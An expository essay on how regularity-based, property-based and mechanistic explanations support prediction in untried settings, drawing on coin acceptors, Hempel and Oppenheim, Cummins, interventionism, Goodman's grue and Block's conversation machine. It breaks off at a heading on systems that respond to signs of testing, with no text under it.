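# Explaining behaviour by regularities and by properties, and when each supports prediction in new settings

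## Three ways to explain what a system does

People explain the behaviour of machines, animals and one another in at least three ways. They may point to a pattern, as when someone says the kettle clicked off because it always does when the water boils. They may name a property, as when someone says a vase broke because its glass was fragile. Or they may describe the system's internal parts. Philosophers of science disagree about which of these count as explanations and how far each justifies predictions. Prediction is hardest in settings where nobody has yet observed the system, because two accounts can fit every past observation and still lead to different predictions about the next.

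### The coin acceptor

An invented example shows how the three kinds of explanation differ. A vending machine has a coin acceptor, the device that takes or returns each coin. Its owner has put in several hundred local coins, all of one denomination and 24 millimetres across, and the acceptor has taken every one. She has also tried about sixty other coins, left over from holidays, and the acceptor has returned them all. None of the sixty is 24 millimetres across, though she has never checked this.

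If someone asks the owner why the acceptor took this morning's coin, she can answer that it takes local coins and rejects the rest, and that this coin was local. She is relying on a *regularity*, a stable pattern that links a system's inputs to its outputs. A *functional explanation* explains outputs as instances of an observed regularity, without describing the system's internal structure.

Her brother thinks instead that the acceptor is sensitive to diameter and takes anything 24 millimetres across. This is a *property-level explanation*, which accounts for the regularity by citing a property of the system. The property may be a sensitivity, as here, or a trait such as caution. Often it is a *disposition*, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, such as salt's tendency to dissolve in water.

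A repairer who opens the case can explain more. Coins go in flat, through a slot just over 24 millimetres wide that stops anything larger. Behind the slot, two parallel rails slightly less than 24 millimetres apart carry the coin by its edges to the cash box. A coin narrower than the gap drops between the rails into the return tray. This is a *mechanistic explanation*, one that describes a system's parts, what they do and how their organisation produces the behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports that philosophers now widely accept a similar "minimal" definition, which does not require a mechanism to work regularly or to serve a purpose.

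A traveller then brings a foreign coin that nobody has tried in the machine, and it is also 24 millimetres across. The owner relies on the regularity and expects the acceptor to return the coin because it is not local. Her brother expects the acceptor to take it. Both accounts fit all the observations so far, but they cannot both be right about this coin. The repairer can work out from the parts that the coin will pass the slot, rest on the rails and end in the cash box. She can also handle a case that diameter alone does not settle. If the slot is 2 millimetres high, a coin 24 millimetres across and 3 millimetres thick will not go in.

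Regularities can be useful for prediction, but the owner picked the wrong one. "Takes coins 24 millimetres across" also links inputs to outputs without describing the inside of the machine, and it gives the right answer about the traveller's coin. But the owner's several hundred trials fit both patterns, so she could not have known from the trials alone which one to apply to the new coin.

*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) gives a similar example involving real machines. It describes a device for detecting US quarters, which Dennett called a two-bitser. A rare-coin dealer had told him that standard vending machines could not distinguish US quarters from the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984. American mints struck the balboas from quarter stock, so the two coins had the same weight, thickness, diameter and material and differed only in their stamped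 designs. Someone who had watched a two-bitser in Ohio for ten years and concluded that it accepted only quarters would have wrongly predicted that it would reject a balboa. Dennett also remarked that someone who knew the relevant physics and the detector's design could predict at least some of its errors, because physical law determines which slugs will fool it.

### Four senses of "functional"

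The label "functional explanation" needs care, because the word "functional" has at least four senses in the literature and writers slide between them.

Here it refers to an *input-output mapping*, which is close to what mathematicians mean by a function. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes the purely behavioural study of a model this way. The model is a function f: X → Y from possible inputs to outputs. Researchers treat it as a black box and look only at pairs (x, f(x)) for inputs x in a finite test set D drawn from X. The owner's several hundred local coins and sixty others make up such a set D. The traveller's coin is in X but not in D, and the pairs the owner has collected don't determine f's output for it.

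A biologist who calls pumping blood the function of the heart may mean the heart's *causal role*, which is what it contributes to a capacity of the whole body, such as circulation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* traces this usage to the philosopher Robert Cummins, who, confusingly, typically uses "property" for the thing that needs explaining. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, calls this kind of account "functional explanation". He gives the example of explaining a refrigerator factory's output by the capacities of its assembly lines, workers and machines, and by how these fit together. Under the definitions above, that is a mechanistic explanation, or most of one, so "functional explanation" can have nearly opposite meanings.

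We can also explain a system by its *purpose*. Aristotle thought that understanding a kidney requires knowing that it is for filtering blood, as well as knowing its material. A part can have a causal role that isn't its purpose. The philosopher Ruth Millikan's example is the heart, which makes a thumping noise as well as pumping. The noise has a role in a doctor's examination, and Cummins was content to call the heart a noise maker relative to an interest in sounds, but biologists do not think that hearts are for thumping. Critics have long objected to talk of purposes in nature. Ernst Mayr's list of objections, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, includes the charge that such talk requires a future result to cause a present trait.

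An artefact's purpose comes from the people who make and use it, and Dennett's two-bitser shows that this purpose may have little to do with prediction. If the machine is shipped to Panama, it will go into the same physical state for the same pieces of metal as before, but different occasions will count as mistakes, since a US quarter is now the slug. On Dennett's view, whether the first balboa it takes counts as a correct detection depends on whether someone selected the machine for that job, but the machine takes the coin in either case.

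The last sense comes from the philosophy of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines *functionalism about the mind* as the doctrine that something is a pain or a belief because of the role it plays in a larger system, not because of what it consists of. This is a thesis about what mental states are, whereas functional explanation is a way of accounting for behaviour. The role includes relations to other mental states as well as to inputs and outputs. Block illustrates the difference this makes with Hilary Putnam's perfect actors, who are in pain but have exactly the behavioural dispositions of people who are not. A behaviourist, who defines pain by such dispositions, would have to deny that the actors are in pain, but a functionalist would not have to.

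Block's other illustration is a Coke machine that takes nickels and dimes and has two internal states. A nickel moves it from the first state to the second, so its response to the next coin depends on its state as well as the coin. Engineers could build such a machine from many different materials, and even scatter its parts around the world and connect them by radio. This is *multiple realisation*, in which systems with different lower-level structures share a higher-level property. The invented acceptor's sensitivity to diameter can also be multiply realised, since a device with no rails could have it by measuring coins with a beam of light.

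### Explaining is not predicting

A person can predict something accurately without being able to explain it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives two standard examples. One can work out a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the elevation of the sun, but neither fact explains why the pole is that tall. One can also predict a storm from a falling barometer, but the barometer's fall doesn't explain the storm.

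Some philosophers conclude that a bare regularity never explains anything. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) applies a mechanistic standard of this kind, under which a model that only relates inputs to outputs is not explanatory, however accurate its predictions. "Functional explanation" is a misnomer by that standard, but the term is still convenient because people do answer why-questions this way, and using it leaves open whether they are right to do so.

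Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare a black-box prediction to a prophecy from an oracle. The oracle gives no reasons that bear on the subject, so a listener can judge the prophecy only on other grounds, such as how often the oracle has been right before. The owner of the vending machine is in the same position with the traveller's coin, and her track record comes entirely from other coins.

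The same paper distinguishes two ways in which an explanation can be faithful to a neural network. It has *behavioural faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatory faithfulness* to the extent that its intermediate steps match the steps inside the network. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, adopt the distinction and add that an interpretation based on behaviour alone describes what a model does but not how. "Takes local coins" is behaviourally faithful to the acceptor over every coin the owner has tried. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness over a particular range of data, so getting the inner steps right for those inputs does not by itself justify predictions about others.

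It is also possible to explain what a system does without being able to predict much about its behaviour in new settings. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, consider someone who wants to explain one precisely bounded input-output mapping, in one artefact at one time. They find it hard to see what this person could want beyond a causal account that fits the mapping. Someone who also wants to know what the artefact will do in new circumstances may have reason to prefer a different explanation.

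Studying a system's parts still requires studying its behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) accepts that a network's success at an input-output task does not reveal how the network performs it. But the paper argues that a strict division between behavioural and mechanistic research is misleading, because researchers need to study behaviour to find out which phenomena need explaining. Similarly, the repairer needs some idea of which coins the acceptor takes before she can tell which of its parts matter.

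### Three kinds of new setting

A *new setting* is a set of conditions that differs from those in which people have observed the system. The inputs, the surroundings, or the system itself may differ.

The traveller's coin is a new input, but the surroundings can change too. Suppose the government withdraws the 24-millimetre coin overnight and issues a smaller one. The acceptor still takes the old coins, because neither they nor the acceptor has changed. Yet "takes local coins and rejects the rest" is now false, because whether a coin is local depends on which coins the government issues. The acceptor is still sensitive to diameter after this change, but some other changes would disrupt that sensitivity. On a ferry in heavy seas, for example, coins of the right size may slide off the rails.

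The repairer changes the system itself by fitting a narrower slot and moving the rails closer together to suit the new money. The acceptor still sorts coins by diameter, but the old figure of 24 millimetres no longer applies. To predict which coins it will take, we must measure the new parts or test again.

Much of the recent evidence on prediction in new settings comes from language models. A *language model* is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text, split into short units called tokens, and returns a probability for each possible next token. In *training*, a program gradually adjusts the weights so that the model does better on a large body of example text. Developers often then train the model further towards the kinds of answer they want. In *testing*, they run the model on inputs held back from training and score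 its outputs.

An input is *out of distribution* if it comes from a different range of cases than the training data. A model trained only on English news reports is out of distribution when someone gives it Latin contracts. An input can be untried without being out of distribution. For example, a local coin fresh from the bank has never been through the acceptor, but it is the same sort of coin as the hundreds that have. Developers commonly assume that a model which scores well on a varied set of held-back inputs will behave similarly in use. Barez and colleagues object that this depends on how the model achieved its score, which developers cannot tell from the score itself.

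The other two kinds of new setting also arise for language models. People rarely use a bare model. They use what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a language model system, software that picks tokens from the model's probabilities and may add tools or automatic instructions. Adding a tool changes the model's surroundings, but it changes the system itself if the whole product is being studied. Anyone making a prediction therefore has to specify whether it is about the model or the product. Retraining changes the system in both cases. Barez and colleagues note that when a model is updated after its evaluation, the results describe an earlier version, and that the mechanism behind a behaviour can change while the measured scores stay the same.

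The coin acceptor raises two questions that apply to any system. When does a regularity that has held so far justify a prediction about a setting where nobody has observed the system? And when must an explanation cite a property because neither the pattern of outputs nor a description of the parts is enough?

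## Does a regularity explain the outputs it covers?

The owner of the vending machine explained what happened to one coin by citing what the machine does with coins in general. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, argued that scientific explanations have much the same form. On their *deductive-nomological model*, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and facts about the particular case. ("Nomological" comes from *nomos*, the Greek for law.)

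### Deriving an event from a law

Hempel and Oppenheim's first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then shoots up. It drops because the glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside the tube. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. They divide the statements in this explanation into *antecedent conditions* and *general laws*. The conditions include that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws are those of thermal expansion for mercury and glass, and a statement that glass conducts heat poorly. Together, the conditions and laws entail that the mercury will drop and then rise.

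In Hempel and Oppenheim's model, an explanation derives E, a sentence describing the event, from statements of conditions C₁, …, Cₖ and general laws L₁, …, Lᵣ. For an explanation to be sound, E must follow logically from those statements, the derivation must need the laws, and the statements must be true and testable by experiment or observation. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring strong evidence instead of truth. But then an account could be a correct explanation until contrary evidence came in, whereas we would normally say that it had never been correct.

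Laws can be explained in the same way. Galileo's law of free fall, for example, follows from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation together with the mass and radius of the earth. Hempel and Oppenheim thought this kind of explanation also applied to psychology, where researchers explain the behaviour of people and laboratory animals by laws of learning, though these are often less precise than the laws of physics.

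In this model, explanation and prediction are almost the same thing. We explain an event if we find the laws and conditions it follows from after it has happened, and we predict it if we derive it from them beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation isn't fully adequate unless it could have been used to predict the event. Their example is a car that overturned "because" a tyre burst at speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone, so by their standard the explanation is incomplete.

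The coin acceptor fits the pattern. Any coin that is 24 millimetres across and thin enough for the slot ends up in the cash box. This morning's coin met both conditions, so it ended up in the cash box. A generalisation about one machine may be too narrow to count as a law. But if the model is right about the general form of explanation, citing a regularity can explain an output without mentioning what is inside the system, and whatever explains an output could also have predicted it.

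### Laws as things to explain

By 2000 few philosophers still defended the covering-law model, because others had found so many counterexamples. In one, a law of optics lets us derive a flagpole's height from its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Cummins (2000), in *"How Does It Work?" vs. "What Are the Laws?"*, calls it something of a scandal that many people still believed the model's central idea, that explaining something means bringing it under a law.

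His case against this belief starts from the premise that laws only describe what happens, and not why or how. One example is Balmer's formula for the light that glowing hydrogen gives off. This light contains only certain wavelengths, which show up as separate lines in a spectrum. The formula gives the wavelengths in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) as

λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

where n is a whole number greater than 2. For n = 3 the fraction is 9/5, so λ is about 6562 ångströms, which is a red line. For n = 4 the fraction is 16/12 and λ is about 4861 ångströms, which is a blue-green one. Lines do appear in those places, and this confirms the formula. But as Cummins points out, nobody thinks that it explains why they are there. It has no term for anything that goes on in hydrogen to produce the light.

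Defenders of the model accept this, and they have looked for a criterion that separates Balmer's formula from the laws that do explain. Cummins suspects they have failed because there is no difference to find. He compares citing a law to the reasoning of the doctors in Molière's satire, who say opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is just a power to put people to sleep. He makes the same complaint about the psychologists' Law of Effect. If a pigeon pecks a key more often once pecking brings food, the law restates this in more general terms.

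Cummins's next premise is that the laws of psychology specify *effects*, regularities that hold of one kind of system because of how that system is built. In the McGurk effect, people who hear one consonant while watching a mouth form another tend to hear something like the consonant that the mouth appears to make. Cummins thinks that citing the McGurk effect doesn't explain why a listener misheard a recording in this way, because the mishearing "just is the McGurk effect". He contrasts such effects with Newton's laws of motion. Everything obeys those laws, so they don't hold because of how a special kind of thing, such as a mind, a liver or an engine, is built, and at that level physicists can only state how things are.

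The remaining premise is that effects need explaining, and that we explain them by the structure of the systems that show them. Nobody would want an axiomatic treatise on the effects of the liver, in the style of Newton's *Principia*. We want to know how the liver's make-up produces them. Cummins concludes that psychological laws are among the things psychologists have to explain, and that they don't do the explaining. (His own proposal is to analyse a capacity into simpler capacities.)

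He thinks the way psychologists write about their results hides this. They often report that a hypothesis "accounts for" some percentage of the variance in their data, but the hypothesis is only that their treatment made a real difference. When they write that a law accounts for the data, they mean that the data support the law.

Cummins's argument depends mostly on the premise that laws never explain. But a law that needs explaining can still explain something else. Galileo's law follows from Newton's, yet it seems to explain why a stone took longer to fall from the roof than from the window. So even if every psychological law is an effect, it might still explain individual cases. To rule this out, Cummins relies on a handful of examples and on the failure of past attempts to find a criterion, so a criterion that worked would greatly weaken his case.

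### Tide tables and falling leaves

Cummins also argues that explanation and prediction can each occur without the other. He thinks people accept regularities as explanations partly because they confuse the two.

Cummins points out that sailors predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them by the moon's gravity, so a regularity can predict outputs without explaining them. He adds that Newton's explanation did nothing to improve the predictions. That probably goes too far, since modern tables combine harbour records with cycles whose periods come from astronomy.

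Cummins's other example is that hammering a nail makes it hot. As he tells it, the leading theory in the seventeenth century treated heat as a substance, caloric, that spreads from hotter things to colder ones. This theory did not explain well how a cold hammer could heat a cold nail, but investigators could still measure and predict the heating. Once we think of heat as vibration, it is unsurprising that blows produce it, but the predictions still come from the measured regularity.

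His example of explanation without prediction is a falling leaf. We understand how gravity and air move the leaf, but nobody can work out its path in advance. Similarly, someone who has the full table of rules for a simple computer can explain everything it is able to do, but may be unable to predict its next output without knowing what state it started in.

This half of the argument is less secure. Hempel and Oppenheim could answer that our explanation of the leaf is incomplete, like that of the burst tyre, and that a full account, including the exact state of the air, would have allowed the prediction. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has even denied that we can explain the leaf's path. Cummins replies, correctly, that she shows only that we can't predict it, but this won't persuade anyone who thinks that explanation and prediction go together. Whoever is right about the leaf, the tide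 tables show that people can predict accurately without an explanation, which is the possibility that matters to someone who has only a record of inputs and outputs.

### Regularities that answer "what if" questions

*Interventionism*, a theory of causation and causal explanation, offers a test for which regularities explain. On this theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An *intervention* is an experimental change to C that can affect E only through C, and a randomised experiment is the standard example. To explain why E has a certain value, we need a true causal generalisation E = f(C) and the actual value of C. The generalisation must also give the right value of E for at least some other values C might have had.

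This keeps Hempel and Oppenheim's derivation but changes what makes it explanatory. The generalisation no longer has to be a law of nature, but we must be able to use it to answer some questions of the form "what if things had been different?" The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave an example of an explanation that fails this test. A man takes birth control pills, and we derive that he won't get pregnant from the true generalisation that men who take the pills don't get pregnant. But he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either, so the pills don't explain why he didn't.

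Balmer's formula seems to fail as well, because its n only numbers the lines, and nobody can change a line's number to see where the line moves. An interventionist can therefore agree with Cummins that this formula doesn't explain the lines without agreeing that no regularity explains its outputs. The McGurk effect passes, because if an experimenter changes the mouth movements on the screen and leaves the sound alone, the listener will often hear a different consonant.

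The two regularities about the coin acceptor also get different results on this test. "It takes coins 24 millimetres across" passes, because filing a coin down to 23 millimetres would change whether the machine accepts it. "It takes local coins" fails, because the machine still accepts a coin after the government withdraws it. So for an interventionist, the owner hasn't explained why the machine took even this morning's coin, although her regularity covers that coin and had been right every time. She would have learned more by filing down some coins and trying them in the machine than she did from her several hundred trials.

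Woodward (2014), in *Explanation in Neurobiology*, used interventionism to examine how mechanistic and non-mechanistic explanations differ. In the version published in 2017, he criticised *mechanists*, philosophers who make descriptions of mechanisms central to explanation. Siegel and Craver (2023) reply to him in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* and quote his example, a type of network model of how people retrieve a whole memory from a partial cue. Such a model leaves out many neural details, but Woodward thinks it can still be explanatory if it gets the dependencies in real neural structures right.

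Michael Rescorla made a similar case in 2018 for *Bayesian* models of perception. These describe how the visual system estimates features such as shape and colour from the light that reaches the eye and from prior probabilities, which past experience can alter. Such a model lets us work out how someone's perception would have differed with different light or priors, even though it leaves out the neurons. Rescorla compares these models to the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, which relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, where R is a constant. He argues that the law has explanatory power on its own, though statistical mechanics, which treats a gas as a collection of tiny interacting particles, can add to it.

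### Why a balloon pops and why gases expand

Siegel and Craver set out the objection to mechanism as follows. Mechanists hold that a model explains a phenomenon only if it describes the mechanism for it. The gas law describes a regularity but no mechanism. So mechanists must deny that citing the gas law and the heating of the gas explains why a balloon expanded. This counts heavily against mechanism, because scientists give such explanations all the time.

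Siegel and Craver reply that the opening premise misstates what many mechanists believe. In their corrected version, a model must describe either an earlier cause of the phenomenon (an *etiological explanation*) or a relevant feature of the mechanism underlying it (a *constitutive explanation*). For example, we can explain a kidney's ability to regulate the concentration of the blood etiologically, by how the kidney developed or evolved, or constitutively, by what its parts are doing now.

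Their main example is Anna, whose balloon pops while she heats it with a hair dryer. Suppose the balloon holds 3 litres of gas at 300 kelvin (27 °C) and the pressure stays the same. The gas law then makes volume proportional to temperature, so heating the gas to 330 kelvin expands it to 3.3 litres, while stopping at 315 kelvin would have left it at 3.15 litres. Because the law shows how the volume would have differed at other temperatures, it helps to explain why the balloon popped. But it doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, since it only describes that expansion more exactly.

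Siegel and Craver argue that the critics confuse two ideas. In the sense that applies to the gas law, a *phenomenological law* is a regularity that depends on more fundamental laws. Such a law can still include real causes, such as temperature in the gas law. "High tide follows low tide" is phenomenological in a weaker sense, because low tide doesn't cause high tide, and the regularity explains neither. A *purely phenomenal model* describes a mechanism's inputs, its outputs and whatever modulates them, but not the relevant causal structure inside. This is a fault only when someone offers the model as an account of how the mechanism works, in which case it fails for the same reason as the dormitive virtue.

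This reply to Woodward and Rescorla succeeds mostly by agreeing with them. Siegel and Craver accept the interventionist account of causal relevance. They also accept that the gas law can explain the popping, and that a Bayesian model can explain why someone perceives a green circle. They reject the charge that mechanists must deny this. Their defence works for the mechanists they name, chiefly Carl Craver himself, David Kaplan and Stuart Glennan. Siegel and Craver allow that the objection may apply better to others, such as Salmon, who did reject the gas law as an explanation because it leaves out the molecules' causal role.

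The memory network shows how little Woodward still disagrees with Siegel and Craver. If the model only summarises which cues lead to which memories, it doesn't explain how the brain retrieves them. If it gets the brain's organisation roughly right, it is already a partial constitutive explanation, because Siegel and Craver ask for only some detail about the mechanism. Woodward seems to lose nothing by accepting this, and he told them that he had assumed his models were true of real brains.

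It is more debatable whether interventions can show which parts belong to a mechanism. Siegel and Craver think interventionists can't simply extend their theory of causes to cover this. For example, removing a brain region might leave someone unable to complete memories only because a neighbouring region swelled after the damage.

The same distinction limits what Cummins can conclude. He is right that the McGurk effect can't explain itself, and that psychologists who have established it still have to find out why it occurs. But because the effect is a causal regularity, it can help explain why a particular listener heard a particular consonant.

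### Where the regularity stops holding

A regularity doesn't have to explain anything to be useful for prediction. A tide table, for example, only has to stay accurate. But it doesn't include the conditions under which it fails. If engineers build a barrier across the mouth of an estuary, the printed times won't change, and sailors have to learn from another source that the times no longer apply.

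Causal regularities have this limitation too, though they survive some changes that break a mere correlation. Interventionists use *invariance* for the range of changes under which a regularity still holds. By the gas law, the 3 litres of gas in Anna's balloon would shrink to 10 millilitres at 1 kelvin. But if the gas is helium, it is liquid at that temperature and ordinary pressure, and nothing in pV = nRT indicates this.

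Sometimes we can find the limits of a regularity by deriving it from something more fundamental. According to Galileo's law, bodies near the ground fall with a constant acceleration, about 9.8 metres per second squared if we ignore air resistance. In Newton's theory the acceleration is GM/r², where G is a constant, M is the mass of the earth and r is the distance from its centre. Near the ground r hardly varies, so the acceleration is almost constant. At a height of about 6,400 kilometres, which is the earth's radius, r has doubled and the acceleration is only a quarter as large. Galileo's measurements didn't show this because they were all made near the ground. Newton's derivation uses more general laws and doesn't describe the inside of a falling body, so we can sometimes find out where a regularity stops holding without examining a system's internal parts.

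## Why different systems fit the same observed behaviour

Galileo's measurements fit both his own law of free fall and Newton's formula, because the two almost agree near the ground and differ much only far above it. This is a case of *underdetermination*, in which the evidence fits several hypotheses that disagree about something nobody has observed. For a system with inputs and outputs, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

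1. People have observed the system in a finite number of cases, and other cases remain.
2. Many input-output functions agree with all of those observations.
3. These functions give different outputs in the remaining cases.
4. So the observations alone do not determine what the system will do in those cases.

The word "alone" matters because there may be other reasons to prefer one function. The premises are hard to deny, and in a small example we can count the functions.

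### Counting the functions that still fit

Suppose a box has a lamp and four switches, A, B, C and D, and whether the lamp is lit depends only on how the switches are set. Each switch is on or off, so there are 2⁴ = 16 settings. A function for the box assigns lit or dark to each setting, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible functions.

Someone tries 12 of the settings. The lamp stays dark in all eight settings with A off, and it lights in the four with A on and B off. She has not tried the four settings with A and B both on. If we write 1 for lit and 0 for dark, and list the settings in binary order from 0000 to 1111, her results are

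00000000 1111 ????

Each test halves the number of functions that fit. After 12 tests, 16 remain, one for each possible set of results at the four untested settings. At each untested setting, the lamp is lit under eight of these functions and dark under the other eight. If she tests a thirteenth setting, eight functions will remain, and they will split four and four on each of the other three settings. After 15 tests, two will remain, which differ only at the last setting. So testing some settings never changes the even split of the remaining functions on the others.

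A few of the 16 functions are easy to put into words. "Lit when A is on" fills the gaps with 1111, and "lit when A is on and B is off" fills them with 0000. A third function, "lit when A is on, unless B is also on and C and D match", fills them with 0110. Most people would prefer either of the first two to the third. But all three fit her results equally well, so this preference must come from something other than the results.

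The number of functions that fit the same observations grows quickly with the number of unseen cases. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied functions of seven binary inputs, which have 128 possible cases. If a learner has seen 64 of them, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 18 billion billion) still fit. A learner that picks one of these at random does no better on the other 64 cases than tossing a coin.

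### Grue

Assuming that a pattern will continue as before does not avoid the problem, because the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that this rule does not pick out one prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out his example, in which a gemmologist has examined many emeralds before some time t and all of them were green. Goodman defines a thing as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t, so no emerald has to change colour to be grue.

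Every emerald in the gemmologist's notebook is both green and grue. So if her notes support "all emeralds are green", they seem to support "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if someone first examines an emerald after t, the first hypothesis predicts that it will be green and the second predicts that it will be blue.

Goodman argued that "grue" is not artificial just because its definition mentions a time, since "green" can be defined that way too. He introduced a partner word, "bleen", for things that are examined before t and blue, or not examined before t and green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen". The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so we can't tell from grammar or meaning which words to use for prediction.

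Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if we can use it for induction. He tied this to the difference between lawlike and accidental generalisations. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, and that some other object would conduct if it were copper. But finding that one man in a room is a third son does not support the claim that all the men in the room are. Both inferences have the same form, so form cannot explain why only the first is good.

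Goodman's solution was *entrenchment*. When two hypotheses conflict and have equally good records, we prefer the one whose predicates people have used more often in past predictions. People have long used "green" in this way, but not "grue". Entrenchment describes how people choose between hypotheses, but it doesn't show that the ones they choose will predict correctly. Howard Kahane argued in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) that entrenchment fails as a solution to the riddle.

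Entrenchment would not have helped the owner of the vending machine either, because "local" and "24 millimetres across" are both ordinary predicates with long histories. On Goodman's definitions, two conflicting hypotheses are both *nonprojectible* if both have support and no counterexamples, and neither has better entrenched predicates. That seems the right conclusion to draw from her several hundred trials. It also means underdetermination doesn't depend on strange words like "grue".

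### Three ways to multiply

The functions for the lamp give different outputs for at least one input. Systems can also give the same output for every input and differ only in how they produce it. Cummins illustrates this with machines that multiply. M1 uses the method children learn at school, multiplying by each digit in turn and adding the partial products. M2 uses repeated addition, so it works out 12 × 7 by adding twelve sevens.

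M1 and M2 give the same products, but we can tell them apart by their timing. M2 takes about twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, which Cummins calls the "linearity effect". M1 takes about the same time for both, because each has two digits, and it slows down only when the multiplier gains a digit. The linearity effect is a side effect of M2's method and incidental to its capacity to multiply, since nobody designed M2 to take that long.

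Cummins then adds M3, which works out the product by some other method, calculates how long repeated addition would have taken, and waits that long before it answers. (He writes that M3 would be hard to distinguish from M1, but he seems to mean M2.) The table uses invented times of one second per addition in M2 and five seconds per digit in M1.

| Observation | M1: partial products | M2: repeated addition | M3: imitates M2's delays |
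|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to 12 × 7 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Time for 12 × 7 | 10 s | 12 s | 12 s |
| Time for 24 × 7 | 10 s | 24 s | 24 s |
| Time for 100 × 7 | 15 s | 100 s | 100 s |
| Time for 100 × 7 with any separate timer disabled | 15 s | 100 s | much less than 100 s |

Cummins suggests three ways to tell M3 from M2. An experimenter might disable the timing part and leave the multiplier working, as in the last row. She might also try very large numbers, since working out the right delay could take so long that M3 answers late. Or she might find that M3's delays change with what it believes or wants, which would show that M3 was calculating them, because an incidental effect of the method would not change in this way.

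Psychologists have had a dispute of this kind about why people take longer to judge whether two shapes match when one has to be turned further to line up with the other. Some researchers think people rotate a picture-like representation in the mind, which takes time. Others think people use what they know about how long real objects take to turn. On the first view, the delay is a side effect, as in M2, and on the second, it is something people work out, as in M3.

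Models that give the same outputs by different methods are *weakly equivalent*, and Cummins notes that in principle we can always construct them. He cites work by Smolensky, Legendre and Miyata on parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. For any parser written in a certain programming language, they showed how to build a neural network that produces the same parses.

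The three machines always give the same products, so someone who only wants to predict products can ignore their other differences until the surroundings change. Such a change can turn a difference in timing into a difference in output. If a new rule cuts off any calculation after 30 seconds, for example, M1 can still multiply by 100, but M2 and M3 return nothing. We could not have predicted this from a list of correct products alone, however long.

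### Hidden states and stored conversations

The lamp depended only on the current switch settings, but many devices also depend on what has happened to them before. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about such a device from the outside. He considered *finite automata*, which are machines with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to a new state or leaves it where it is, and the state determines the output. Moore proved that for any experiment on such a machine, some other machine would have given the same results, even though a further experiment could tell the two apart.

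A coin acceptor could have a hidden counter that goes up by one with each coin and makes it return every coin after the thousandth. A thousand trials would not distinguish it from an acceptor without a counter. Two thousand trials would expose this counter, but not one that runs to two thousand.

The experimenter can predict more if she knows a limit on the number of states. For example, a lamp with one button and at most three states must soon start repeating itself, and six presses are enough to determine how it will respond to every later press. A long enough experiment also works for machines with more kinds of input, provided the machine can get from any state to any other. But the limit on the number of states is a fact about the inside of the machine, and she can't learn it from the experiment.

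In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine that answers from memory alone. It takes an hour-long Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour, so a large team of programmers could in principle list every one in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next sentence. After the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

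Block argued against the view that intelligence is the ability to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. His machine can do this for an hour, yet he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour already shows that it lacks intelligence, so we don't need to consider its inner processes.

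An hour's transcript could have come from either Aunt Bertha or the machine, but what happens after the hour matters more for prediction. Aunt Bertha can go on talking, while the machine has reached the end of its list. Block considers the objection that a fair test would have no fixed length. He answers that people also have limits, since they forget, lose their minds and die. A critic could reply that people could go on for ever if they had unlimited memory and nothing interfered. Block accepts that this may be true, but points out that the critic is now distinguishing memory from language processing, and so describing mechanisms as well as behaviour.

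Nobody could build the full list of sensible conversations. Block uses an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences in an hour. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The size of the list doesn't weaken his argument, because a definition of intelligence has to cover every possible case, but it does help in predicting a real device. If a machine of ordinary size can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, it isn't using a complete list, just as a machine with three states can't contain a counter that runs to a thousand. A smaller list is harder to rule out. Block suggests that a machine with a limited store of replies and some conversational tricks might do as well as most people, because people get bored and stop paying attention.

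### Systems that respond to signs of testing

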